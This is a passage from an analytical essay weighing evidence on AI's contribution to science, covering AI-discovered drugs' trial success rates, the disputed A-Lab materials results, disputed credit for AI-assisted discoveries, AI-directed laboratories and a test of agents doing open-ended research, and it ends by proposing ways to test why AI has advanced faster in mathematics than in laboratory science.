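If these rates held, and AI-discovered drugs then did as well as others in Phase III and regulatory review, about 18% of those that entered trials would reach patients, compared with 7.9% of all drugs. But with only ten drugs in Phase II, the true success rate for that phase could plausibly be from 17% to 69%. Companies also differ in what they call "AI-discovered", and some of these drugs are old molecules for which AI found a new use.

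AI would plausibly help more in Phase I drug trials than in Phase II, because success in Phase I depends largely on a molecule's chemistry, which AI can partly predict. Phase II is often the first real test of whether the drug's target matters for the disease, and AI has shown no clear advantage there.

Two other drugs fit this explanation. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill found with physics simulations and machine learning, succeeded in Phase III trials in 2025. Doctors already had an approved drug that acts on the same protein, so the biology was known and the remaining problem was to design a better molecule. The company Recursion chose REC-994 for a disease of blood vessels in the brain after AI analysed images of cells. Early scans of patients suggested a benefit, but Recursion dropped the drug in 2025 when longer follow-up failed to confirm it.

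Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals is much more sceptical. According to NDTV, he said that Vertex tested roughly 50 AI companies on 10,000 drug compounds and that none produced a working drug on its own. A test of so many companies would be useful evidence, because firms that sell AI tools mostly publicise their successes. But NDTV doesn't explain what Vertex asked the companies to do. "On its own" is also a demanding standard, since human chemists working alone from a list of compounds would probably fail too. Leiden's account is a good reason to distrust sales claims, but it doesn't show that AI adds nothing when used with a laboratory.

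NDTV reports that, as of 2026, no AI-designed drug had achieved full clinical adoption. This is weaker evidence against AI drug design than it seems, because trials usually take ten years, and a drug on that schedule would have had to enter them by 2016 to be adopted by 2026.

### The dispute over the A-Lab

Tests take much less time in materials chemistry than in medicine. In November 2023 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and measure the result with X-rays. Software chooses the recipes and changes them when they fail. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of 58 compounds that computers had predicted but, as far as the team knew, nobody had made before.

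A group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had often misinterpreted the X-ray patterns. It had also modeled each element as occupying its own positions in a crystal, although in many real materials two elements share the same positions at random. The group thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known materials of this kind.

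Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, replied that the experiment was meant to show that an automated laboratory could make predicted compounds. He accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray patterns better. The critics have the better case on novelty, the paper's most exciting claim. But the robots worked around the clock without much help, so the experiment still showed that a machine could take over much of the manual labour.

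The A-Lab made its samples in 17 days, but critics published their full analysis in a journal about four months after the A-Lab paper appeared. The problem came from the software, which couldn't reliably identify what the lab had made, and not from the robots or furnaces. Chemistry has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean that would have rejected the mistake immediately.

### Who discovered the enzyme system

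On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, people had done much of the slow work before Claude began, so the discovery isn't an example of reasoning from published data replacing laboratory work, and the time Claude took can't be treated as the time the whole discovery took.

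In 2025, Google's "AI co-scientist" took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés of Imperial College London had spent about ten years reaching the same explanation, which his team had not yet published. *New Scientist* later pointed out that the system had been given an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer. The system did only the last step of reasoning in those two days, while the team had also spent its ten years on the experiments that made that step possible and those that confirmed it.

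Human scientists also build on their colleagues' findings, so neither case is a reason to dismiss the AI's work. But when someone claims that AI did years of research in days, both cases suggest asking how many of those years' experimental results the AI already had.

### Laboratories that AI directs

In May 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse described Robin, a system of AI agents that proposes experiments and analyses the results. Robin suggested that ripasudil, a Japanese glaucoma drug, might help people with dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The whole project took about two and a half months. People carried out the experiments, which tested the drug only on cells in a dish.

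In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making one standard protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. People still had to prepare and load the chemicals, and the mixture may not work as well for other proteins.

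Each round of this experiment tested about 6,000 mixtures in parallel, far more than a chemist could prepare by hand. But GPT-5 had to wait for each round to finish before it could learn from it, so the number of rounds determined the minimum time. A 40% saving is modest compared with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though each test was short and gave a clear numerical result. Slow experiments therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between mathematics and laboratory science. Part of the reason may be that earlier chemists had already found fairly good mixtures.

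### Complete research projects

Most of these examples start with a problem that people have already chosen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested something closer to a whole project. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

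Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge a rival attempt at their own question too harshly. The result is informative mainly because AI research involves almost no physical work. The agents could run a program and find out whether it worked, often within minutes or hours, but no automatic check existed for whether the experiment answered the question or whether the conclusion was worth publishing.

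### Two explanations of the gap

People who expect bottlenecks can say that AI has succeeded where answers are quick to check and struggled where they are not. This matches Mukunda's prediction of rapid gains in mathematics and perhaps little elsewhere. Quick checking also helps during training, because a model can attempt millions of mathematical problems and have a computer mark every answer. Nobody can mark millions of proposed treatments for Alzheimer's disease, so a model can't learn to design them in the same way. If this is the main reason AI has done better in mathematics than in medicine, a better model in 2028 would improve on today's models much less in medicine than in mathematics.

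Others can reply that laboratory science is only a few years behind. Insilico chose rentosertib in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the drugs in the 2024 count came from similarly old systems. Even a perfect drug designed by a model in 2026 couldn't have finished its trials yet, so the absence of such drugs is almost no evidence about what current models can do. This is a good reason not to treat AI's record in medicine as conclusive. But the argument depends on trials delaying the benefits of better design, which is much of what the sceptics claim.

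Neither explanation accounts for everything. Feedback can't be enough by itself, because AI left most of Epoch AI's 68 problems unsolved even though a solution to each would have been easy to check. The unforced Navier–Stokes problem also remains open. A simple delay doesn't explain why the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test did the engineering well but the research badly, since the same models did both. This difference looks more like the effect of training on tasks that a computer can mark.

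The two explanations therefore differ most clearly on whether a model that becomes much better at problems with automatic marking also becomes better at problems without it. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test would be an inexpensive way to find out. Independent judges could compare papers by people and by successive AI systems without knowing which were which. If acceptance rates for the AI papers rose about as fast as the systems' scores in mathematics, the lack of automatic marking would look like a temporary obstacle. If mathematics scores kept improving while the judges went on rejecting the AI papers, the feedback explanation would be much stronger.

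Laboratory fields could provide a second test because their experiments take very different amounts of time. A chemist can measure a catalyst's activity in a day, but it may take years to learn whether a reactor wall will last. If progress depends on how quickly experiments produce results, better AI should soon bring large gains in work on catalysts and much smaller ones in work on reactor walls. If AI is limited mainly by its ability, a better system should improve both by choosing better candidates from the start, although confirming that a wall lasts would still take years.

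Drug trials will provide the most relevant evidence for medicine, but at the usual pace, a molecule that entered trials at the end of 2026 would not finish Phase II until late 2032. Forty Phase II results would probably be enough to detect a real improvement. About 12 of the 40 molecules would succeed if AI chose targets no better than people do, compared with about 20 if it raised the Phase II success rate to 50%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.
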